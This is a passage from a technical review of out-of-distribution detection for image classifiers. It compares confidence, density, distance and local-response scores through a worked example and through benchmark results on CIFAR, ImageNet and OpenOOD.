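On Swin-B, a transformer, ASH had an AUROC of 16.5%, so it usually ranked a novel image as more familiar than a familiar one. Hassan and colleagues blame layer normalisation and activation functions smoother than ReLU. These can't be the whole explanation, since ConvNeXt-B has both and ASH did not fail this badly on it. They also point out that layer normalisation, unlike batch normalisation, doesn't use statistics stored from training.

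How well a detector works also depends on how the network was trained. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers, including two versions of ResNet-50. ReAct lowered the energy score's FPR@95 from 47.3% to 42.1% on the version trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, but raised it from 95.9% to 99.4% on the other. Across all 44 networks, ASH accepted 90.7% of novel images on average, compared with 52.7% for plain softmax confidence.

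Evidence on feature length is mixed too. Müller and Hein say that the shorter features reported for novel inputs come mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and that the pattern "does not hold generally". PostMax, a 2024 detector, divides the logits by feature length because its developers found longer features for novel images on large datasets. Van den Bergh and colleagues found shorter features for novel images in their own ImageNet networks, but PostMax still improved detection there. Dividing by length leaves mainly the angle between the features and the class weights, so the direction of the features may have been more useful than their length.

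Müller and Hein's results also favour direction over length. They studied a density-based detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the training features. In a Swin transformer, images with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether or not they were. The detector missed many single-colour images, which often have short feature vectors because they activate little in the network. It failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images. When Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to length 1, it failed none, and average FPR@95 across the 44 networks fell from 42.5% to 34.9%.

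## What local response, confidence and density each measure

Local response measures how strongly local neurons respond to an input, confidence measures the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class, and density measures how common such inputs are in the training data. A detector can use any of these as its score, but they can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

### Three test points

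In a simple example, the input has a single feature x and there are two equally common classes. Each class is normally distributed with variance 2, one centred at −2 and the other at 2. The logits −x and x give exactly the correct class probabilities, so no classifier can do better. The test points are 0, midway between the classes; 2, at the centre of a class; and 20, nearly 13 standard deviations from the nearest centre.

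Softmax confidence measures how clearly an input belongs to one class rather than another, assuming it belongs to one of them. It is 0.5 at 0, 0.98 at 2 and 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at 20. The high value at 20 is correct because an input there, if it came from one of the two classes, would almost certainly have come from the one centred at 2.

### Confidence scores

ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017, modifies softmax confidence. It divides the logits by a temperature T and moves the input a small step ε in the direction that raises the confidence of the predicted class. The step helps if it raises confidence more for familiar inputs than for novel ones.

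The energy score, which ReAct also uses, is T log(exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …), where z₁, z₂, … are the logits and the temperature T is usually 1. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes this score as a detector and calls its negative the energy. At T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence is the largest logit minus the energy score.

GEN, short for generalized entropy, comes from Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*. It adds up one term per class:

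GEN = Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

A high GEN score indicates a novel input. The recommended γ is 0.1, which makes the score sensitive to all the probabilities and not just the largest, according to the pytorch-ood source code. For example, the probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 have the same confidence as 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but the first set has a GEN score of 1.97 and the second has a score of 2.26. With many classes, the sum can be limited to the largest few probabilities.

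### Density and distance scores

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves rather than their labels. One type, the flow, learns an invertible function g that turns training images into samples from a simple distribution, usually a normal one. The density of an image x, also called its likelihood, is

p(x) = p_normal(g(x)) × |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant measures how much g stretches the space around x.

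A cheaper approach, as in DDU, fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. The Mahalanobis score, the distance that Müller and Hein studied, is

min over k of (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

Here f is the feature vector, μₖ is the mean of class k and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by their density under the nearest class.

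The relative Mahalanobis score takes the squared distance to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance under a single normal distribution fitted to the training features of all classes together. A direction in which all classes have the same distribution adds the same amount to both distances, so it cancels. This removes irrelevant variation, but it can also make the score miss an input that is unlike the training data. If the example had a second feature with the same distribution in both classes, the inputs (2, 0) and (2, 1000) would get the same relative score.

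Nearest-neighbour scores assume no particular distribution. They use the distance to the closest training example, or to the kth closest.

### Local response

The local-response score is the largest output of a local network, which in the example has one neuron per class, centred on the class mean. The table includes a Gaussian neuron, with output exp(−d²) at distance d, and a compact-support neuron, with output max(0, 1 − d²). ODIN uses T = 10 and ε = 0.1. The nearest-neighbour score uses six training examples, at ±1, ±2 and ±3.

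| Score | A high value means | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | familiar | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ODIN | familiar | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Energy score | familiar | 0.69 | 2.02 | 20.0 |
| GEN | novel | 1.74 | 1.34 | 0.04 |
| Density | familiar | 0.104 | 0.144 | 9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Mahalanobis | novel | 2 | 0 | 162 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | novel | 2 | −0.67 | 95.3 |
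| Nearest neighbour | novel | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Gaussian neurons | familiar | 0.018 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ |
| Compact support neurons | familiar | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All four confidence scores rank the input 20 as the most familiar and 0 as the least, so they separate ambiguous inputs from clear ones. The density, distance and Gaussian scores rank 20 as the least familiar, so they separate near inputs from far ones. The compact support neurons reject both 0 and 20 and can't rank them.

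At 0, the density is high but the local response is low. The density is 72% of its value at 2 because the classes overlap, which makes inputs near 0 common. The Gaussian neurons respond at only 1.8% of their maximum because they are narrower than the classes. With an output of exp(−d²/4), which matches the spread of the classes, they would respond at 37%.

The energy score looks out of place among the confidence scores, because *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) presents the energy as a substitute for −log p(x). In the example, the true log density is

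log p(x) = log(exp(x) + exp(−x)) − x²/4 + constant

The first term is the energy score. The second, which is −100 at x = 20, makes the density vanish far from the data. The network can't learn this second term from softmax training, because that training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. The energy score of an ordinary classifier therefore tracks density only if the overall level of its logits happens to track density.

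A score can compare an input with class averages and still not be local. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) compares an input's features with the average features of each class in several layers, and uses the largest cosine similarity in each layer. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. On a line, 2 and 20 point in the same direction, so both have the maximum similarity of 1 to any positive class average.

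### When a sum of local neurons is a density estimate

Kernel density estimation places the same bump on each of N training examples and takes the average. With Gaussian bumps in D dimensions, the estimate is

p̂(x) = (1/N) (β/π)^(D/2) Σᵢ exp(−β‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The factor in front of the sum is the same for every x, so a sum of RBF neurons is proportional to a density estimate if one neuron is centered on each training example and all neurons have the same width and positive weight. The constant factor doesn't change the order of the scores, so the sum and the estimate have the same AUROC and FPR@95.

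With the six training examples and β = 1, the sum is 0.77 at 0 and 1.74 at 2. Dividing by 6√π (about 10.6) gives density estimates of 0.073 and 0.163. The true densities are 0.104 and 0.144.

Let zₖ be the sum over the examples of class k. The total over all classes measures density, and zₖ divided by that total estimates the probability of class k, which gives a confidence score. This division removes the evidence that an input is far from the training data. At x = 20, the total is about 3 × 10⁻¹²⁶, but the estimated probability of the class centred at 2 is within 10⁻⁶⁵ of 1.

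Training changes the meaning of the sum because it can make weights negative. Suppose the first logit is the output of a neuron at 2 minus the output of a neuron at −2, and the second logit is the reverse. With neurons of the form exp(−d²/4), the largest logit is 0.98 at x = 2. It is zero at x = 0, where both neurons output 0.37 and cancel out, and practically zero at x = 20, where both outputs are practically zero. A detector that uses the largest logit, as Barbu and Mou's does, therefore can't distinguish an ambiguous input from a distant one, even though the hidden neurons' outputs differ between the two.

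Learned weights also don't have to reflect how common an input is, which can be an advantage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed, so a model of breed frequencies makes dogs look 100 times more novel than cats. A local network with one output per breed could respond equally to dogs and cats.

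Learned centres weaken the link to density further, because a neuron can end up where there are no examples, as in Barbu and Mou's unpruned network.

### Why generative models prefer house numbers

Density-based detection assumes that the model's density is close to the true one and that novel inputs have a low true density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found a case in which at least one of these assumptions must be false. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and compared the densities it gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to images of house numbers.

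The density figures are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for the photographs and 2.39 for the house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values, this difference makes the density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher for house numbers. A flow trained on clothes also gave digits a higher density than clothes, and single-colour images got a higher density than photographs. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failures.

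Likelihood fails in only one direction. In *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026), its AUROC was 4.6% when CIFAR-10 was familiar and house numbers were novel, and 95.4% when the roles were reversed.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the pixels. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the photographs. In a normal distribution over 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all samples lie about 55 from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but practically no samples fall there. Novel inputs with half the standard deviation lie about 28 from the centre, so they get a higher density than familiar ones. As this explanation predicts, moving pixel values towards grey raised the density of both photographs and house numbers.

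*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) drops the assumption that novel inputs have low density and proposes checking whether an input's log density is close to the average for familiar inputs. In the normal example, this test flags inputs at distances of both 28 and 80. The paper also reports that results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

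Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider the typicality test arbitrary. If each entry in a long sequence is 1 with a probability of 75% and 0 otherwise, typical sequences are about 75% ones. The all-ones sequence isn't typical, yet it is more probable than any typical sequence. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so neither size nor probability justifies excluding the all-ones sequence.

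One explanation for why a model can assign higher density to novel images than to familiar ones is that its density estimate is wrong. A source of CIFAR-10 photographs would presumably never produce a house number, so the true density of house numbers should be zero. Even a tiny error can make novel images more probable than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 100 novel ones. If a model moves 0.01% of the probability to the novel images, each of them becomes slightly more probable than any familiar image. The average log probability of familiar images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, and the model generates a novel image only about once in 10,000 samples.

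*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) likewise argues that the generative models don't fit the true distribution, and *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the failure mainly to optimisation. But better optimisation may not fix every model. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation for flows that stretch space equally everywhere, and it predicts a higher density for images of house numbers whatever the flow's parameters.

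Compact support prevents one of these errors, because the layer can't give a small response to every input as a generative model can. In this respect, the layer is closer to methods that estimate the boundary of the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector needs only this boundary if all novel inputs lie outside it. However, classification training doesn't fit the balls tightly to the boundary.

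Local networks are still vulnerable to novel inputs that vary less than familiar ones. In the normal example, a neuron at the centre responds more strongly to novel inputs at a distance of 28 than to familiar ones at 55. Putting a neuron on every training example doesn't help, because the centre is closer to a typical training example (about 55) than a new familiar input is (about 78). Nearest-neighbour scores have the same weakness. The practical effect depends on where the feature extractor places novel inputs. In Liu and Qin's classifier, house numbers were closer to the origin than photographs were, but also outside the class clusters.

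### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would be unreliable even without any estimation error. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether an object is anomalous depends on the object and not on how someone records it.
2. An invertible change of coordinates preserves all the information in the recording.
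3. With unlimited data, a detector should therefore give the same answer in any coordinates.
4. Density changes with the coordinates, so a density threshold alone can't define an anomaly.

The fourth step follows from the formula for flows, since stretching the space around a point lowers the density there. In the three-point example, we can replace x with u, the share of the training distribution that lies below x. The test points become 0.5, 0.749 and 1 − 10⁻³⁷. Familiar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 at all three points and no longer distinguishes 20 from the others.

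Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can put the points in any desired order of density. In two or more dimensions, a change can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution the same. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which the change moves the anomalies to where ordinary data is densest, so a search for low-density points misses them.

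Correct class probabilities don't depend on the coordinates but distances do, so this objection affects local networks and not confidence. A neuron centred at u = 0.749 is 0.249 from the ambiguous point and 0.251 from the distant one, so it responds almost equally to both. Canevaro and colleagues' histogram rescaling is a similar change of coordinates, applied to each feature separately.

The third step of the argument is about unlimited data. Le Lan and Dinh accept that with limited data, a good choice of coordinates carries useful knowledge about which inputs are similar, and they ask researchers to state and justify that knowledge. For a local network, the relevant choice is the feature extractor, which training usually optimises for classification rather than meaningful distances.

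The argument also assumes that the training distribution has a positive density everywhere. Zhang and colleagues reply that if the density is exactly zero in some region, no invertible change of coordinates can move points from there into a region where it is positive. In principle this favors compact support, because whether a point lies outside the data doesn't depend on the coordinates. But its distance from the data does, so a change of coordinates can bring a novel point so close to the data that a ball of any practical size also covers it. Le Lan and Dinh add that even slight Gaussian noise makes every density positive everywhere, and they doubt that real distributions are completely separate.

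Their preferred remedy is to divide p(x) by q(x), the density of novel inputs. Changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. However, someone has to guess q. If novel inputs are spread evenly between −50 and 50, the ratio is 10 at 0, 14 at 2 and 9 × 10⁻³⁵ at 20, so a detector would reject 20. If they instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the ratio is 0.03 at 0 and enormous at 20, so a detector would reject 0 and accept 20.

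### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues extend the criticism from density to nearly all detectors. The odds that an input x is novel are proportional to q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of novel inputs and p the density of familiar ones. Neither p nor the class probabilities determine this ratio. In their example, familiar and novel inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively. Scoring inputs by the correct density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity makes its density completely wrong but raises AUROC to 92.1%, because smaller values then score as more familiar.

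Experiments with confidence scores show that uncertainty about an input's class differs from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. The opposite case occurs with ImageNet photographs of several objects, which resemble the training data but have no single correct label. Confidence scores separated these from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

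Distances between features fail to separate new inputs from training data when the network gives both similar features, which is called feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A local network on these features would fail too, because it would respond to most dogs as it does to cats.

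To estimate how much of the error comes from overlap between familiar and novel features, researchers trained a linear classifier to separate them, using examples of both. Even with features from a large DINOv2 model, its AUROC against new ImageNet classes was more than five points below 100%. They call this shortfall irreducible for any detector, but a detector with curved boundaries, such as spheres, could in principle separate features that no linear classifier can.

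Another part of the error comes from directions in feature space that don't help to identify novel inputs. When Li and colleagues used novel images to select the useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one novel dataset made detection worse on others. A round RBF neuron weights all directions equally, so it can't give the useful ones more weight. Equal weighting may still be better than using the spread of the training data. In one test with ImageNet features, detection improved steadily as the covariance moved from the fitted one towards a round one, even though the model then described familiar images less well.

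Some detectors, like SNGP, measure uncertainty about the network's weights. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, such a detector got worse as the number of familiar examples grew. This part of the objection doesn't apply to local networks, because how a neuron with a fixed centre and width responds to a distant input doesn't depend on that number.

Zhang and colleagues proved that practically any detector that scores inputs one at a time does no better than guessing on some novel sources. For example, a source that produces only the class centred at 2 has a different distribution from the training data, but each of its inputs looks ordinary. Every detector therefore needs an assumption about which novel inputs matter. For local networks, the assumption is that these inputs have features far from the training features.

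Li and colleagues suggest adding an extra class for everything else, but this needs examples that represent the novel inputs. They tested a network whose familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It detected bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice. They acknowledge that in many applications, such as self-driving cars, each novel input is different.

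A user may also want to know whether the classifier is extrapolating, rather than where an input came from. The classifier is extrapolating when an input's features are far from all the training features, and this is a reason for caution whether the input is a new kind of object or an unusual view of a known one. A weak local response is useful evidence of extrapolation, but a strong one doesn't show that the answer is right, as the dogs among the cats demonstrate. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a classifier to handle blurred or noisy images correctly rather than flag them. A detector that rejects every unusual image would be too strict for these users.

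Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that among these indirect scores, in convolutional networks, those based on the margin between classes worked best on near OOD images, and those based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on far ones. This fits the three-point example if near OOD inputs tend to fall between classes, like 0, and far ones outside them, like 20.

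They also used how tightly a network's training features clustered to predict which detectors would suit it, without any novel images for that network. On a different architecture, the performance gap between the best detector on the predicted shortlist and the best one available was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. This measure counts only the best detector on each shortlist, so a user would still have to choose from the shortlist.

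## Results on standard benchmarks

Early papers on local networks each reported results on a few pairs of datasets. Later ones mostly use OpenOOD v1.5, a shared suite that supplies the datasets and, for many tests, the trained classifiers. Local networks do well on some of these tests, but often against baselines that are weak or not directly comparable.

### What the test suites reward

In the simplest tests, a classifier learns one dataset and has to reject another. Barbu and Mou tested whether a digit classifier could reject handwritten letters, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs reduced to small grey images. A plain convolutional network already had an average AUROC of 98.9% on these three, so a better detector could gain at most 1.1 points. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leave more room for improvement, especially when a network trained on one has to reject the other.

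Some dataset pairs are flawed because their classes overlap. Barbu and Mou counted all ImageNet validation images as novel for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but more than a tenth of ImageNet's thousand classes are dog breeds, and CIFAR-10 has a dog class. If a tenth of the images counted as novel look exactly like familiar ones and a detector separates all the others perfectly, its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. Any further gain would come from rejecting images of dogs. OpenOOD removes such overlapping images.

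OpenOOD divides its novel datasets into two tracks. For a detector trained on CIFAR-10, the near track consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far track consists of MNIST digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For one trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 takes the place of CIFAR-100 in the near track and the other datasets stay the same. The near track tests whether a detector can recognize a new kind of object in a familiar sort of picture, while on much of the far track it can succeed just by detecting that the picture looks different.

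In the results that Canevaro and colleagues list for CIFAR-100 classifiers, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers was much better at recognising a change of style than at recognising new objects. Its AUROC was 98.2% on MNIST digits, which differ in style from the training photographs, but only 43.9%, worse than guessing, on CIFAR-10 photographs, which show new objects in a similar style.

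The full-spectrum track penalises such a detector by adding harmless variations to the familiar test data, such as corrupted photographs and drawings of known classes. For ImageNet, these come from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set; ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images; and ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions.

AUROC is an average over familiar inputs. If a detector scores 90% when the familiar data are ordinary photographs and 50% when they are drawings, it scores 70% when they are an equal mix of both. Adding drawings to the familiar data can therefore lower a detector's score by 20 points, even if it is no worse at recognising new classes in ordinary photographs.

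### The compact support network on digits and small photographs

Barbu and Mou compared two versions of their network with several alternatives. One trains only the compact support layer and the output layer on top of a frozen feature extractor, while the other also fine-tunes the extractor. ACET, one of the alternatives, trains an ordinary network to give low confidence on noise altered to look familiar. The table shows classification error and the average AUROC over three novel datasets.

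| Method | MNIST error | MNIST AUROC | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.53% | 98.9% | 5.99% | 86.5% | 26.18% | 76.6% |
| RBF network | 0.65% | 96.1% | 18.40% | 77.7% | 50.23% | 67.1% |
| ACET | 0.66% | 97.0% | 8.44% | 89.7% | 32.24% | 79.5% |
| DUQ | 0.57% | 98.8% | 6.73% | 85.9% | 31.60% | 73.7% |
| SNGP | 0.54% | 98.7% | 6.35% | 89.1% | 26.30% | 76.8% |
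| Compact support, frozen extractor | 0.52% | 99.6% | 7.28% | 87.4% | 30.89% | 80.4% |
| Compact support, fine-tuned | 0.50% | 99.6% | 6.18% | 87.9% | 24.46% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.50% | 99.0% | 4.83% | 89.0% | 22.43% | 80.4% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.51% | 99.0% | 4.59% | 89.7% | 21.86% | 80.8% |

Among single networks, the compact support network had the best average AUROC on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but ACET and SNGP did better on CIFAR-10. The plain network made slightly fewer classification errors on CIFAR-10, so Barbu and Mou's claim that their fine-tuned network had the lowest error of any single network is true only on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

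The results on house numbers strongly affect these averages. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuned compact support improved on the plain network by 7.9 points against house numbers, 2.7 against ImageNet and 1.2 against CIFAR-10. ACET's lead on CIFAR-10 also comes from house numbers, where it scored 98.1% and fine-tuned compact support scored 90.0%. Against CIFAR-100 images, the harder test, compact support scored 88.2% and ACET scored 85.2%.

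The ordinary RBF network misclassified half of the CIFAR-100 test photographs, and it detected out-of-distribution inputs less well than the plain network on both CIFAR datasets. A network that hasn't learned its own classes has little chance of recognising inputs from outside them, so these scores reflect the difficulty of training RBF neurons more than the effect of local responses.

It is less clear that locality explains the compact support network's gains. Barbu and Mou plotted AUROC as the shape parameter α rose from 0 towards 1. On the photographs, AUROC stayed flat at first and then rose only slightly. It should have risen much more if locality were the main reason for good detection. The plain network's results in the table come from the published code for DUQ, not from the same network at α = 0, so differences in training could account for part of the gain in both accuracy and detection.

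The score doesn't rely much on exact zeros. Most CIFAR-100 images produce nonzero activations in the CIFAR-10 network, so the detector has to distinguish them from CIFAR-10 images by the size of the output, as it would in an ordinary network.

Barbu and Mou left ensembles out of their ranking because they take longer to train. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five had a higher AUROC than either compact support network and made fewer errors. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's AUROC was practically equal to theirs, and it again made fewer errors. A compact support network took about a quarter of the ensemble's training time, and only one network has to run at test time, so it is a reasonable substitute where computing power is limited.

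### Borrowed scores and unstable baselines

Barbu and Mou copied ACET's scores from the paper by Hein and colleagues that introduced it, where the plain network was much weaker than Barbu and Mou's. On handwritten letters, Hein and colleagues' plain digit classifier had an AUROC of 88.3%, and ACET improved this to 91.2%. Barbu and Mou's plain network scored 98.3% on letters. In their table, ACET therefore appears seven points worse than the plain network, although it did better than the plain network in the only experiment where both had the same training. The two papers may also have used different selections of letters.

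The same problem affects any comparison between papers. CIFAR-10 against house numbers is probably the most common test in this literature, and the usual baseline is a plain softmax classifier. Its AUROC was 70.3% in Padhy and colleagues' experiments, 89.9% in Barbu and Mou's, 90.6% in the DUQ paper, 93.2% in van Amersfoort and colleagues' and 94.4% in Mukhoti and colleagues'. Even without the lowest figure, the baseline varies by 4.5 points, which is more than most of the improvements these papers report. The networks differ in architecture and training, and a score of 92% would be higher than some of these baselines and lower than others.

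Barbu and Mou also tuned the two methods differently. They chose α for compact support by test error. They trained DUQ with 42 combinations of length scale and penalty strength and kept the one with the best trade-off between test error and AUROC, so the novel test images influenced the choice. This favored DUQ, but its average AUROC was still lower than that of compact support on all three datasets, which makes this one of the more convincing comparisons in the paper.

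### Stacked RBF layers on identical features

Khanna and colleagues tested their stacked RBF layers on OpenOOD with features from a frozen network. They also ran seven existing detectors on CLIP and DINOv2 features, which removes the largest source of unfairness in the comparison. The table shows AUROC on the near and far tracks for four training sets, including ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet.

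| Detector and features | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far | ImageNet-1K near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF layers, ResNet | 88.9 / 90.0 | 77.3 / 80.5 | 81.0 / 89.1 | 74.3 / 86.6 |
| RBF layers, CLIP | 95.8 / 98.5 | 86.5 / 96.0 | 85.1 / 94.8 | 72.0 / 88.5 |
| RBF layers, DINOv2 | 96.0 / 97.6 | 89.2 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 96.8 | 78.8 / 92.6 |
| Softmax confidence, DINOv2 | 86.7 / 90.3 | 83.9 / 87.3 | 79.1 / 86.3 | 67.8 / 73.0 |
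| GEN, DINOv2 | 97.0 / 97.9 | 88.4 / 91.7 | 88.0 / 94.1 | 70.2 / 75.2 |
| Distance to class prototype, DINOv2 | 97.6 / 98.7 | 94.9 / 96.4 | 92.6 / 97.8 | 83.6 / 94.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, DINOv2 | 98.3 / 99.2 | 95.2 / 97.5 | 94.8 / 98.9 | 83.8 / 96.3 |

The results depend heavily on the feature extractor. Replacing ResNet features with DINOv2 features raised the RBF network's AUROC by an average of 8.3 points over the eight tests. CLIP features raised it by as much as 15 points, on far images for CIFAR-100, but lowered it by two points on near images for ImageNet-1K. The detectors in OpenOOD's published results used ResNets, so Khanna and colleagues' comparison with them is weak evidence about RBF layers when the RBF network uses CLIP or DINOv2 features.

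With ResNet features, the RBF network scored above the average post-hoc detector and below the best one in every column. The average is low because it includes several methods that fail badly. On near images for CIFAR-10, the average was 79.2%, while plain softmax confidence reached 88.0% and the RBF network 88.9%, less than a point higher. The comparison also puts the RBF network at a disadvantage, because its extractor stayed frozen while the rival methods used networks trained for each task.

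On identical CLIP and DINOv2 features, the RBF layers beat softmax confidence in all sixteen comparisons. Khanna and colleagues conclude that RBF layers are inherently better than linear layers at detecting novel inputs. But the softmax baseline appears faulty, because its FPR@95 was exactly 100% in fourteen of the sixteen cases, even where its AUROC was close to 90%.

Rounding would explain this. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit leads by about 17. OpenOOD sets the threshold to flag 95% of novel images. If more than 5% of them have a confidence of exactly 1, the threshold has to include that value, so the detector flags every familiar image too. Such ties also lower AUROC, because the detector can't rank images that all score 1.

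GEN's results support this explanation, because GEN also responds to very small probabilities, which don't round away so easily. On the near track for CIFAR-10, GEN and softmax confidence differ by only 0.2 points with OpenOOD's own networks, but by 10.2 points with DINOv2 features. GEN also beat the RBF layers on CIFAR-10. An ordinary linear layer can therefore carry a good novelty signal that is lost when the confidence is rounded. On ImageNet-1K, however, the RBF layers beat GEN by 8.7 points on near images and 17.4 on far ones.

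Relative Mahalanobis, which fits only class means and covariances, beat the RBF network in all eight comparisons with DINOv2 features and in six of eight with CLIP features. The RBF network won the other two, both on CIFAR-10, by 0.02 points on near out-of-distribution images and 0.65 on far ones. These results are good evidence against the RBF network because both methods used the same features and relative Mahalanobis is simple.

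Distance to a class prototype is an even more informative comparison. This method, a variant of a detector called SHE, stores one representative feature vector per class and measures the straight-line distance to it. An RBF neuron of fixed width centred on the prototype would rank images the same way. On DINOv2 features, this distance also beat the trained stack in every column. Measuring distance evidently works well on these features, but several layers of learned centres, widths and weights made detection worse.

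One possible reason is that Khanna and colleagues gave each hidden layer only 50 centres, even for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, so a single neuron had to cover several classes and perhaps the space between them. The gap to relative Mahalanobis on near images was 2.3 points for CIFAR-10 and between 4.5 and 6 points for the three datasets with more classes. They didn't report a test with more centres, so this remains a guess.

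The RBF layers did better against nearest-neighbour distances, beating them in 14 of 16 cases. On CLIP features from ImageNet-1K, the RBF layers reached 72.0% on near images and 88.5% on far ones, compared with 57.8% and 61.1% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Learned centres can therefore work better than raw distances to single examples.

With DINOv2 features, the RBF network classified 85.3% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 87.6% for the linear classifier. On ImageNet-1K, the RBF network was more accurate, at 78.6% compared with 77.9%.

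### Spline detectors on near and far images

Canevaro and colleagues applied their spline detector to OpenOOD's trained ResNet-18 classifiers, three for each CIFAR dataset. Moody and Usevitch did the same with feature histograms. They also combined the histogram score with softmax confidence by adding a tenth of the confidence's logarithm. Because all the detectors in this table work on the same trained classifiers, their results are easier to compare than those of Barbu and Mou or Khanna and colleagues. NAC (neuron activation coverage), a recent competing method, checks whether neurons are in states that the training data covered.

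| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| GEN | 88.2% | 91.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| NAC | 90.9% | 94.6% | 75.9% | 87.1% |
| Spline networks | 91.0% | 95.7% | 77.2% | 86.6% |
| Histograms | 88.9% | 95.1% | 68.3% | 86.6% |
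| Histograms and confidence | 89.1% | 95.2% | 75.3% | 88.2% |

The spline detector was best on both CIFAR-10 tracks, though only slightly on near images. On CIFAR-100, it and both histogram methods did very well on far images but worse than plain softmax confidence on near ones. This weakness was greatest when CIFAR-10 supplied the novel images. In that test, the spline detector scored 73.0% and histograms alone 63.6%, compared with 79.4% for GEN.

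This matches Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's systematic comparison of November 2025, in which margin-based scores did best on near out-of-distribution images. A CIFAR-10 photograph may have ordinary values for most features and still leave a CIFAR-100 classifier undecided between two classes. That indecision lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't show up in histograms of feature values. Adding confidence to the histograms raised their score on near images for CIFAR-100 by seven points, but they still trailed confidence alone by five.

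Canevaro and colleagues rank detectors by their average AUROC over the novel datasets, each counted equally. Since four of the six datasets are far, this favours detectors that are strong on far images. The spline detector averages 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 83.4% on CIFAR-100. Histograms with confidence average 93.2% and 83.9%, so they do better than the spline detector on CIFAR-100 while storing many fewer numbers.

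If the near and far tracks count equally instead, the leading scores on CIFAR-100 are 81.9% for the spline detector, 81.8% for histograms with confidence, and 81.5% for both relative Mahalanobis and NAC. These differences are too small to establish a winner. The three classifiers also gave quite different results, and Canevaro and colleagues found no significant difference between the spline detector and some rivals whose overall AUROC was four points lower.

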